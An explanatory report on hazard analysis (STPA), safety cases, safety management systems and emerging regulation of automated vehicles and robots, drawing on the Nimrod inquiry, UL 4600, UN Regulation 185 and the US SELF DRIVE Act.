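The NRC sponsored a study of whether its own staff could learn the method. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops in which 59 staff members used STPA to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. This is encouraging for regulators who want to check a company's work, but an STPA expert ran the sessions and wrote most of the report, and no group of staff looked for the same flaws with another method.

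There is even less evidence for driverless cars. In *AV-PsySafe*, Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues adapted STPA to look for psychological harm to people in automated vehicles. They tried it on one invented case, in which a car swerves during a lane change and will not hand over control. Diemert and Weber applied their version to three systems that change their own behaviour while running. Both papers show that engineers can apply the method to such machines, but neither compares it with another method. No such comparison on automated vehicles or robots seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so the case for using STPA on them rests mainly on evidence from nuclear plants and students, and on the kinds of accident it was designed for.

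### How much depends on the analysts?

NRC staff who took part in the study warned that an analysis depends on the competence of the people doing it. They also wrote that the agency had no criteria for judging that competence, and no sufficiently specific criteria for judging the results. This is a serious problem for a regulator, because a careless analysis can have the same tables and diagrams as a careful one.

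The usual reply is that every method depends on its analysts, and Stetkar's complaint about the standby controller supports this. Thomas and colleagues also report that a small team with varied backgrounds can achieve consistent results, but they do not measure how well teams working separately agree, which a regulator would need to know.

STPA also has no clear rule for when to stop. Thomas told the NRC's advisers that the guide phrases come from control theory and that no unsafe command could fall outside them. Even if he is right, this covers only the commands that the analysts have drawn. A diagram has a finite number of commands, and the tables can be manageable. In the turbine example, the analysts considered two plant conditions, three valve positions, three speeds, three flows and two states of the enable signal, for a total of 108 combinations, which Thomas said came down to about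 seven rows. But there is no similar limit on the causes in step four, or on what analysts might have left out of the diagram.

Two teams working separately could provide a rough estimate of how many hazardous scenarios both missed. Suppose Team A finds 40 scenarios and Team B finds 30, with 20 in common. Team B found half of Team A's scenarios. If it also found half of all scenarios, the total is about 60. Together the teams found 50, so they missed about 10. The true number is probably higher, because an obscure scenario is hard for both teams to think of, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

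A hazard analysis also goes out of date when the system changes. Diemert and Weber distinguish systems that choose among settings engineers have already shown to be safe from systems that can generate new settings while running. Safety assessment of the new settings has to continue during operation. A company that updates its cars' software every few weeks faces a milder version of this problem, and has to decide after each update which parts of the analysis to repeat.

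### Adding probabilities

STPA lists scenarios but doesn't estimate how likely they are. A company with 200 scenarios and enough money to address 50 has to rank them. Ranking by severity would put a rare fatal accident above a common one that breaks someone's arm. Estimating probabilities would help, but EPRI's *Digital Systems Engineering Framework* says there is no agreed way to do this accurately for systematic errors in digital control systems.

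HAZCADS avoids part of this difficulty. Analysts use STPA to find the unsafe control actions, and use fault trees and risk matrices to determine how much each one matters. They then set a target for reducing each risk, and designers try to meet it.

The school bus example shows how this can work. Suppose that the company will accept at most one collision with a child per 100 million confirmations, and that a wrong confirmation leads to a collision only if the car's own emergency braking also misses the child. If the braking misses one child in 100, then wrong confirmations of this kind must be rarer than

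10⁻⁸ / 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶

or one in a million. The fault tree has turned an unknown probability into a requirement. The company could test it by reviewing about 3 million confirmations, and finding no such error in them would support the claim with 95% confidence.

STPA can then show that this calculation is too optimistic. Low sun that blinds the cameras may spoil both the assistant's video and the car's view of the child. In the worst case, the braking never helps when the assistant is wrong, so wrong confirmations must be rarer than one in 100 million. The company would have to review about 300 million confirmations to show that, so it would probably do better to add a sensor that works in glare.

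EPRI's presenters told the NRC's advisers that information should pass both ways, so that analysts who find a hazard with STPA check whether the fault tree includes it. Dennis Bley, another adviser, objected to having separate groups do STPA and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). "There ought not be PRA folks and STPA folks," he said. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory have also tried to join the two approaches for redundant safety systems in *Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis* (Bao, Shorthill and Zhang, 2020).

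Hazard analysis can also make testing more productive, and Thomas and colleagues suggest using STPA to generate test cases. For the robotaxi company, an obvious test case is a simulation in which every car in the city requests help within a few minutes. Engineers could run it with different numbers of cars and assistants, without any road testing. They would still need records from real outages to know how often the cars request help and how long assistants take to respond.

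## What do safety cases and safety management systems add?

Hazard analysis gives a company a list of scenarios and constraints, but it doesn't show that the finished system handles the scenarios and meets the constraints. Companies use a safety case to show this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because software, staff and routes change, companies also need a safety management system, which is the set of responsibilities, procedures and checks an organisation uses to find and control hazards over a product's life. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) says that safety cases developed in response to industrial disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

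### The parts of a safety case

Imagine a driverless shuttle that runs between a railway station and a hospital on a two-mile loop, by day, at up to 15 miles an hour. Its operator claims that it is acceptably safe to carry passengers there. Nobody can test such a broad claim directly, so the operator divides it by hazard, using a method such as STPA to find the hazards. The shuttle might hit someone, throw standing passengers to the floor by braking hard, or block the ambulance entrance. The operator keeps dividing until it reaches claims that evidence can support. One of these concerns a pedestrian crossing outside the hospital:

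| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle stops for people on the crossing |
| Argument | It needs 11 metres to stop, and its sensors detect people from 15 metres away |
| Evidence | Brake measurements, and 300 test runs in which it stopped for a dummy every time |
| Assumption | Gardeners keep the hedge beside the crossing low |
| Possible defeater | The sensors may not detect a small child from 15 metres |

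The 11 metres consist of 3.4 metres travelled during a half-second reaction time and 7.5 metres of braking gentle enough that standing passengers don't fall.

The 300 test runs show, with 95% confidence, that the shuttle would fail to stop for a similar dummy less than 1% of the time. If 100 people a day cross in front of it, it could still fail to stop for about one of them a day. The operator would need more evidence, perhaps from tests of a separate emergency brake.

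A crash record can also serve as evidence. Suppose the shuttle has driven 25,000 miles without injuring anyone. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so they would drive 25,000 miles without one 91% of the time. The shuttle's record is therefore very weak evidence that it is safer than they are. A much longer record could support a claim about how often the shuttle injures people, but not the claims that the ambulance entrance stays clear, that somebody trims the hedge, or that next month's software will work as well as this month's.

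### Reasons to doubt the argument

A defeater is a reason to think that part of the argument is wrong or unsupported. Hawkins distinguishes rebutting a claim from undercutting it. A video of the shuttle driving past a child on the crossing would rebut the claim that it stops for people. Learning that all 300 tests used an adult-sized dummy would undercut the claim. The shuttle might still stop for children, but the tests would give little reason to think it does.

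Hawkins proposes a method in which developers look for defeaters each time they divide a claim, rather than leaving the search to a reviewer at the end. They can answer a defeater with evidence that it is mistaken, or change the design. If the doubt concerns a document or a test, they can give reasons to trust it. If it concerns daily operation, they can make somebody, such as the gardeners, responsible for the assumption, or monitor the assumption once the system is in use.

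Hawkins illustrates this with a small, invented example of an insulin pump. The developers' list of hazards contained low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Then someone found reports of allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps. The developers added that hazard to the list, added a new branch to the argument, and arranged for users to report any further hazards. The example shows an advantage over a pass-or-fail test, because passing every test for the original three hazards would not have revealed the fourth.

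### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is an American standard for building and assessing safety cases for autonomous vehicles. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published it in April 2020, with Koopman as its principal author. The third edition added driverless trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023).

The core of the standard is a long checklist. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that chapters 5 to 17 set out what the safety case must contain, in numbered clauses with more detailed prompts. The standard labels each prompt mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended or "pitfall". The topics include risk analysis, testing, maintenance, and people who interact with the vehicle without driving it. A company working through the list should notice, for example, if it has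 never thought about who inspects its sensors.

According to UL, UL 4600 sets neither an acceptable level of risk nor pass-or-fail criteria for safety. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A federal brake test, by contrast, requires every car to stop within the same distance. Two companies could follow UL 4600 and accept quite different risks, provided that each justified its choice. The standard adds breadth, but a regulator who wants a minimum level of safety still has to set one.

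### Indicators that an assumption has failed

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements meant to show when a claim or assumption in the safety case is no longer true. Koopman's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) proposes a stricter definition, under which an indicator needs a measured value, a threshold, and a claim that becomes false when the value crosses the threshold. The rate at which a camera misses pedestrians, say 1%, is not an indicator by itself, because whether that rate is acceptable depends on the other sensors. Ride smoothness usually isn't one either, since it may have nothing to do with safety.

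For the shuttle, a useful indicator would be the share of people on the crossing whom it first detects from less than 11 metres away. If the threshold is one in 1,000, 3,000 people in a row without a late detection would support the claim with 95% confidence. At 100 people a day, that takes a month. A growing hedge would show up as more late detections, possibly long before anyone was hurt.

Engineers call measurements of this kind leading indicators, while crashes and injuries are lagging ones. Koopman (2021) gives other indicators, including how often a car enters the buffer zone around a pedestrian and how often several sensors fail together. TRL's *In-use monitoring of AVs* recommends that regulators use both leading and lagging indicators to monitor vehicles in use, because traffic safety statistics alone are not sufficient. Leading indicators give faster warnings, but only about problems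 that people have thought to measure.

Some indicators make sense only for a whole fleet. Suppose a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, and the fleet has one in its first 10 million. This would happen about 10% of the time even at the permitted rate, so it is a warning but not proof that the true rate is higher. Two incidents in that distance would happen only about 0.5% of the time.

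### Keeping the case valid

In-service monitoring means collecting and acting on evidence about a system's safety after it has been put to use. A safety management system assigns people to watch the indicators and gives them the authority to respond. At the shuttle company, it would specify who inspects the hedge, who approves software updates, who speaks to the hospital, and who can stop the service without the sales department's approval.

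Changes are the hardest part to manage. If the operator ran the shuttle at 20 miles an hour to keep to the timetable, it would need about 18 metres to stop but would still detect people from only 15 metres away. The brakes and sensors would be as reliable as before, but the claim about the crossing would be false. A safety case lets an engineer trace the change from the speed limit to the claims that depend on it, instead of relying on somebody to remember the connection.

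The update behind Waymo's school-bus recall changed predictions that an older feature relied on. If Waymo's engineers had recorded this dependence as an assumption, they would have had a reason to retest the feature before releasing the update, though they might still have missed the problem.

Hawkins recommends that the safety management system also include periodic reviews of the case and a way to learn of incidents involving similar products. While engineers assess a new defeater, the company may have to restrict the autonomous system or stop using it. The approach also suits systems other than vehicles. In a September 2025 MIT report, Leveson, Thomas and colleagues recommend safety management systems for hospital software, based mainly on hazard analysis, prevention, and treating safety separately from reliability.

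A company that updates its software every few weeks can hardly rewrite a safety case of hundreds of pages by hand each time. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, from a 2024 seminar, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues called for tools that re-evaluate a safety case as new evidence arrives. They found that progress is difficult because safety cases have no standard structure, and because some researchers treat them as models for a computer to evaluate and others as documents for people to read.

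### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The contractor, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the aircraft 18 months earlier. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

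Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case contained many errors and missed the main dangers. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without checking it properly.

The Review traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A safety case is meant to examine hazards, but engineers relied on the aircraft's good service record instead, and writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise.

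But Haddon-Cave found that a safety case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the loss of XV230. The Review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety, and Haddon-Cave (2017) repeated the proposal in a lecture. Britain also created an independent regulator for military flying, the Military Aviation Authority. Its manual, *MASSC*, warns of the pitfalls found in the Nimrod case and treats an effective safety management system as part of a sound safety case.

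Paperwork is still a problem. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect ever read one.

### Do safety cases work?

Leveson believes that the Nimrod's problems are typical. People who argue that a system is safe tend to look for support and overlook flaws, which psychologists call confirmation bias. In a mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes* (Leveson, 2014), she argued that a required process avoids this bias because engineers do not choose which information to give the regulator. She also thinks that reviewers share the bias of the people making the argument, and that American regulators lack the expertise to judge each argument on its own terms. In her slides, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she adds that one can always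 argue that something is safe, and that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work.

Leveson's point about bias is convincing, but a required process is only a partial remedy. Engineers can follow a process carelessly, and the results of hazard analysis, including her own method, depend on the analysts. A process also has to suit the product. Rules based on decades of accidents are a good guide to designing a familiar aircraft, but there is much less experience to draw on for a driverless shuttle.

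Defenders of safety cases say that experienced regulators dealt with these problems long ago. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* agrees with most of Leveson's recommendations but says that mature systems such as Britain's have largely adopted them, and that North Sea data do not support her criticism. Such data are weak evidence either way, because offshore safety rules, regulators and technology all changed after Piper Alpha. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another contributor to the mailing list reports seeing no systematic bias among assessors who use safety cases. This testimony is useful, but people are poor judges of bias, including bias in colleagues they respect.

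Direct evidence of what safety cases add is scarce. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who generally found safety cases helpful for explaining safety to colleagues in other fields, but complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced people. A NASA-sponsored review by Rinehart in 2017 collected the benefits that proponents claim. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins weigh such claims against the objections. They reject some objections, such as the idea that engineers always write the case after finishing the design, but take confirmation bias seriously. Whether safety cases are effective and worth their cost is still an open question, though Habli et al. point out that the same is true of most safety activities.

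A single figure for confidence in the whole case, which a regulator might prefer, depends on how the doubts about individual claims are related. Suppose that the shuttle's case rests on 20 claims, all of which must be true, and that the assessor is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the assessor's confidence that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If all the doubts come from one shared weakness, that confidence is 95%. If exactly one claim must be false but nobody knows which, it is zero. NASA researchers who reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice, and showed that the methods can give implausible results.

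### Making the search for flaws part of the work

Independent review is the usual protection against a biased author. Reviewers can bring knowledge of accidents elsewhere and notice assumptions the author never wrote down. However, QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod case shows that independence is not enough. The reviewer also needs time, expertise, and the standing to reject the case.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby go further with a set of proposals called Assurance 2.0, under which engineers would build arguments from a few standard kinds of step and justify each step separately. They would search for defeaters and record how they dealt with them. They would also record any remaining doubts in the case and judge how much they matter. The goal is an argument so well supported that no credible new information would change the decision.

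Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to weigh evidence by how well it distinguishes a claim from its opposite. For the claim that the shuttle can detect small children, its 300 successful stops for an adult-sized dummy are weak evidence, because they would be almost as likely if the claim were false. Stopping for a child-sized dummy 60 times in a row would be much better evidence, because a shuttle that missed children 5% of the time would have only a 4.6% chance of doing so (0.95⁶⁰).

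This way of working addresses Leveson's complaint that authors look for support rather than flaws. It doesn't guarantee that they will find the important flaws, and an author under pressure can fill a safety case with trivial defeaters. No one seems to have shown that it leads to fewer accidents than an ordinary safety case.

### Design, management and governance

A safety case can also be too narrow. If its authors consider only the machine, they will miss risks that come from managers and regulators. McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Safer Complex Systems*, offer a framework for finding such risks. It has a layer for tasks and technology, one for the management of individual systems, and one for governance, which includes regulation. Applied to the Nimrod and to the San Francisco blackout, the layers contain quite different problems:

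| Layer | Nimrod XV230 | Waymo in the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks and technology | Escaping fuel could catch fire | Cars waited for confirmation at dark traffic lights |
| Management | Nobody tracked trends in fuel leaks; the safety case missed obvious risks | Staff could not handle the surge in requests; the service kept running |
| Governance | Budget cuts and reorganisation distracted the defence ministry; no independent regulator oversaw it | Companies did not have to tell the public how often their cars need help |

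McDermid and colleagues also separate controls applied by engineers during design from those applied by people during operation. For Waymo, a design control would be software that rarely needs help at a traffic light that has lost power, and an operational control would be a rule for parking cars when the queue grows. The framework sorts causes and controls, so it can't show which cause mattered most. But it makes it harder for analysts to stop at the technical layer, as they usually do in a failure analysis.

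The report finds that existing safety controls work where people use them, and that some industries have reduced accidents steadily for decades. But it warns that systems are becoming complex faster than engineers and regulators are learning to manage them. The operator of one shuttle can probably keep its safety case up to date with a spreadsheet and a weekly meeting, while a company with thousands of cars depends on phone networks, electricity suppliers and city officials that it doesn't control.

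### Safety cases for robots

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, covering workplaces, nuclear power, railways, shipping, the environment and aviation. The evidence called for at the workshop included an explicit list of assumptions about what the robot can do and where it will work. A safety case should also cover how the robot behaves when something goes wrong, and show that people can step in when necessary. Tests should show that the safety system is independent of the AI it supervises, so that one mistake doesn't disable both.

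*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) concludes that assuring autonomous systems is still an unsolved problem. It describes 11 case studies, including a robot arm for catching space debris. The arm's engineers wrote 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and applying the right force, and added software to check them while the arm was running. The checks caught faults that the engineers had introduced on purpose. In tests on a physical arm, some requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation ran into hardware limits. A safety case that relied only on the simulation would have contained an undetected defeater.

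Both reports come from workshops, so they provide expert opinion and demonstrations rather than measurements of how many accidents safety cases prevent. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose reusable example cases that companies could adapt to new robots. These would save work and spread good practice, but a company that reuses a case also takes on its assumptions, which may not hold in a new setting. For example, the safety case for an inspection robot in a sealed room at a nuclear site does not need to cover strangers. A company that reused it for the same robot beside a railway line could overlook trespassers, because the original case would not mention them.

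## How far have regulators adopted system-level assurance?

The European Union has required safety management systems for fully automated vehicles since 2022. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that writes common vehicle rules adopted two instruments on automated driving systems, both built around safety management systems and safety cases. This is a substantial move towards system-level assurance, meaning reasons and evidence that a whole system, with its operators and surroundings, is acceptably safe. But the new rules cover a single type of vehicle in much more detail than a fleet and its remote staff.

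### The two UN instruments

UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 set very similar requirements for two legal systems. Regulation 185 was made under a 1958 agreement, under which a government authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other member countries recognise the approval. The global regulation was made under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists Regulation 185 as applying to cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

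Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria (session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

A manufacturer must have an audited safety management system for the ADS's full life cycle, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. It must also submit a safety case, with claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver.

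The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that each test environment is credible. An assessor then runs "confirmatory" tests to check the manufacturer's claims. In April, the European Commission proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that would let the assessor choose scenarios inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it, and run them in simulation. The Commission also wanted user tests to include people other than engineers.

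After release, the manufacturer must report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The aim is for authorities to learn from vehicles in use as well as from approval tests.

How well system-level assurance works will depend on the details of the rules. SAE, an engineering standards body, proposed guidance under which a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. This is sensible for minor faults, but it could bring back a weakness of reliability-based rules by letting a manufacturer call a flaw as rare as the one behind Cruise's dragging crash acceptable. Another SAE proposal is stricter. If an ADS helped to cause a collision during approval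 testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and show that it had addressed it before approval, even if every part had worked as specified.

### Who checks, and from when

Under Regulation 185, the authority that grants approval reviews the safety case. Under the global regulation, a designated assessor may review it, depending on the country. According to Sidley, authorities may also ask for audits, demonstrations or more tests.

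Under mutual recognition, countries rely on the competence of each other's approving authorities. In January, Switzerland's representative asked whether the draft's requirements for authorities' competence also applied to countries that receive vehicles approved elsewhere. The British representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A country could therefore admit driverless cars even if none of its officials had ever assessed a safety case for one. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but a mistake by one authority could put unsafe cars on the roads of many countries.

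Regulation 185 can enter into force on about 30 January 2027 at the earliest, although UN News reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them objected within six months. If it is adopted, it will still not bind a country that has objected or has given notice that it will not apply the regulation from the date it enters into force.

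The global regulation does not bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the regulation. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. China's representative said in January that her country was basing a national regulation on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

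### The American requirement for objectivity

The United States voted for the global rules, and NHTSA described them as the world's first unified framework for fully driverless vehicles. But all NHTSA standards must be "stated in objective terms", including the ADS performance standards it is preparing.

A duty to submit a convincing argument would probably not meet that condition. Two competent assessors can read the same safety case and disagree, much as the two dummies in the 1972 airbag case could give different results. A manufacturer also could not be sure in advance that its argument would satisfy an official.

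NHTSA could require only things that an official can check objectively, such as a safety case that contains a hazard analysis and a named executive's signature. These requirements would survive a challenge more easily, but they would offer weak protection, since the Nimrod's safety case would probably have met them.

The agency is also working on voluntary guidance, which does not have to be objective in this sense. In July 2026 it opened a docket for comments on possible chapters, including safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance and emergency responders. The comment period runs until July 2027 and may be extended, according to a summary of NHTSA's presentation to the UN drafting group (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

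### The SELF DRIVE Act

Congress could settle the matter by changing the law. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (H.R. 7390), which Representative Bob Latta introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 5 February 2026, would ban the sale of an ADS unless its manufacturer had developed a safety case for it. The safety case would have to support the manufacturer's conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". It would describe the hardware, software, operational design domain and hazard analyses, and explain how the ADS deals with pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses.

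The manufacturer would choose its own acceptance criteria and show the safety case to the government on request. Nobody in government would have to read it before the car went on sale. But under the original bill, a state could not ban the sale of an ADS if the manufacturer had developed a safety case for it, even one that no official had reviewed.

Three days later, Representative Gus Bilirakis had a substitute text ready for the committee. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) requires the safety case to support the conclusion that the ADS "meets the need for motor vehicle safety". This may not be a weaker standard, though it sounds like one, because federal law already defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk.

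The substitute also added a list of elements that a safety case *may* include:

- the manufacturer's safety management system
- procedures for checking updates before release and, if necessary, rolling them back
- monitoring in use, with safety performance indicators and thresholds for intervention
- a way to use lessons from incidents in later designs

The original bill did not mention any of these, so the list is arguably an improvement. But they are the parts that keep a safety case valid after the car goes on sale. The UN rules make safety management and monitoring compulsory, while a manufacturer could comply with the American bill by describing its car well at release.

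The bill's data rules may be its most useful part for outside researchers. Manufacturers would report every quarter the miles their ADS had driven, so researchers could calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo. But this requirement would lapse five years after the final rule, and protections for confidential business information would limit what the government could publish. The original bill would also end NHTSA's existing crash-reporting order for ADS vehicles once the new system applied.

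Both versions leave the detail to a federal standard due by 30 September 2027. In October 2026, NHTSA was still presenting the safety case as a possible chapter of its voluntary guidance.

### Britain and California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility more clearly than either UN instrument. The government authorises a vehicle as self-driving only if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how it drives. When nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a separately licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. One company can do both jobs, but it then has both sets of duties. The Act also provides for inspectors who, like air accident investigators, investigate incidents to learn from them and not to assign blame.

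Much of this depends on regulations that ministers have to write. In June 2025 the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of passenger services from spring 2026. The Act's safety standard closely resembles the UN's, so a British safety case could probably reuse much of the work done for Regulation 185.

California has concentrated on how driverless cars behave on its streets. Since July 2026, a 2024 state law has let police issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can also order a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The state's 2026 rules give companies 30 seconds to answer calls from emergency officials. Representative Mullin's federal bill would apply similar limits nationally.

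These duties are easy to check, since officials only have to measure response times. Waymo's hotline would have broken the 30-second rule during the San Francisco blackout. But a company could answer every call promptly and still have hundreds of cars waiting at junctions without working traffic lights. The rule would help the fire service report a blocked street, but the company would still have to clear it.

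### Three hazards as a test

One test of the new rules is whether they would have made companies deal beforehand with the hazards behind recent accidents and disruptions. The table applies this test to overloaded remote staff, obstructed emergency services and a faulty update sent to a whole fleet.

| Hazard | UN Regulation 185 | SELF DRIVE Act, committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Overloaded remote staff | No specific clause. Paragraph 6.1.2.3 on unreasonable disruption of traffic may apply | None |
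| Obstructed emergency services | Paragraph 6.1.2.3, and a duty to respond to instructions from road-safety agents | Proposed section 30130(b)(5)(F): detect and respond to emergency vehicles and personnel |
| Faulty update across a fleet | General duties of safety management and monitoring. No fleet recovery plan | Section 30130(b)(2)(A)(i): a safety case for each version. Rollback is optional under (b)(4)(B) |

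The UN rules are weakest on remote staff. The drafting group lists remote assistance among the topics the first version does not address. In April, the research group WMG pointed out that the draft of Regulation 185 used the word "remote" 19 times but defined only remote termination, in which somebody disables the ADS from a distance. WMG asked for definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

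A diligent authority could still ask about staffing. If cars wait in a junction for 20 minutes because nobody answers their requests for help, they are surely disrupting traffic unreasonably. But tests of single cars would not reveal understaffing, and no clause specifically requires the authority to ask how many cars the staff can support at once. In October the United Kingdom suggested possible new requirements for how an ADS should perform when expected remote support does not arrive.

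Regulators give more attention to emergency services. The ADS must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from police and similar officials. Under British guidance proposed in April, these may include instructions to pull over, give way or avoid a particular road, and may come through sirens, lights or written signs. The manufacturer may also rely on remote intervention, or let the official drive the car.

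This flexibility has a drawback in a citywide emergency. If a car relies on remote staff to move it out of an ambulance's way, that strategy will fail when the staff are overloaded. A safety case that treated blocked ambulances and overloaded staff as separate hazards would therefore overstate how well the car handles either.

Faulty updates fall under the general duty to manage safety over the vehicle's life. A separate rule, UN Regulation 156 on software updates, requires that a vehicle can restore its previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails or is interrupted. This requirement would not have helped with the update that led to Waymo's school-bus recall, because that update installed correctly.

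The American bill's requirement of a safety case for every version is stronger on paper. A company that updates its software every four weeks would need 13 safety cases a year. Ideally, engineers would use each one to check which old assumptions the update had broken. But the company could more easily reuse the previous safety case with a new version number, and an official who reads safety cases only on request might not notice.

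In October the European Commission proposed filling some of these gaps with an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures, a division of duties between manufacturers and operators, and explicit links from monitoring to corrective action and review of the approval. These changes are directly relevant to the blackout and the school-bus recall. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group expects intermediate proposals for amendments by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029. Companies will probably expand their fleets considerably before then.

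The Commission also proposed leading safety performance indicators, such as near misses. It tested some of them on human driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The gap to the vehicle ahead indicated higher risk in a randomly chosen crash than in a randomly chosen piece of normal driving 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

That is good for a single measurement, but the indicator would make a poor alarm. If the risk scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes would also flag about 20% of normal driving. Almost all the alarms would be false because crashes are rare. The indicator is more useful for noticing that a fleet has started to follow other cars more closely after an update. It would not reveal a queue of cars waiting for remote assistance, because stationary cars are not following other cars.

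### Expertise, secrecy and cost

Regulators who give up fixed tests need people who can judge safety arguments, and it is not clear that they have enough of them. Assessment is also getting harder. Japan has asked the drafting group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. An assessor has less to examine in such a system, and an investigator may be unable to find the root cause of a crash. The drafters are still correcting the rules. The United Kingdom found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. It also noted that the rules do not cover how an ADS may be reactivated after a fault clears.

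The UN forum is responding mainly by helping authorities learn from each other. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a series of workshops on applying the rules began on 15 October 2026, and guidance on interpreting the rules went to the forum in November. The workshops and guidance should make assessments more consistent, but they cannot replace experience, and the guidance creates no new obligations.

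Steven Shladover, an engineer with more than 50 years' experience in transport technology, would give regulators a stronger role than the American bill does. In *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, published in Scientific American, he proposes that state or federal regulators approve a safety case before the cars go into service. He also wants audited safety management systems and reports of near misses as well as crashes. The company would have to show how it had reduced the risk from each foreseeable hazard, using quantitative evidence from supervised driving on real roads. Supervised driving can provide this evidence for common hazards, but it provides little evidence about very rare ones or about what remote staff do when no one is in the cars.

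Outsiders may never see the evidence that persuaded a regulator. Companies have a fair claim to protect their designs, and they may report problems more candidly if competitors cannot read the reports. But secrecy makes it harder for researchers and city officials to notice what an assessor missed. Some withheld information also reveals little about a company's technology, such as the count of stops that Waymo at first withheld after the blackout. Regulators could reasonably keep software details confidential and publish mileage, serious incidents and the main claims of the safety case. The Commission's October proposals include confidentiality rules for sharing monitoring data, so the question of what should be public is still open.

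Manufacturers' freedom to choose their own criteria is a more serious problem under self-certification. The UN rules at least fix a benchmark, and an authority can refuse approval if a manufacturer interprets "competent and careful" too generously. Under the American bill, NHTSA could normally object only after the cars were on the road. Some freedom is unavoidable, because a hospital shuttle and a motorway lorry need different criteria, but a manufacturer should have to justify its choice to somebody who can reject it.

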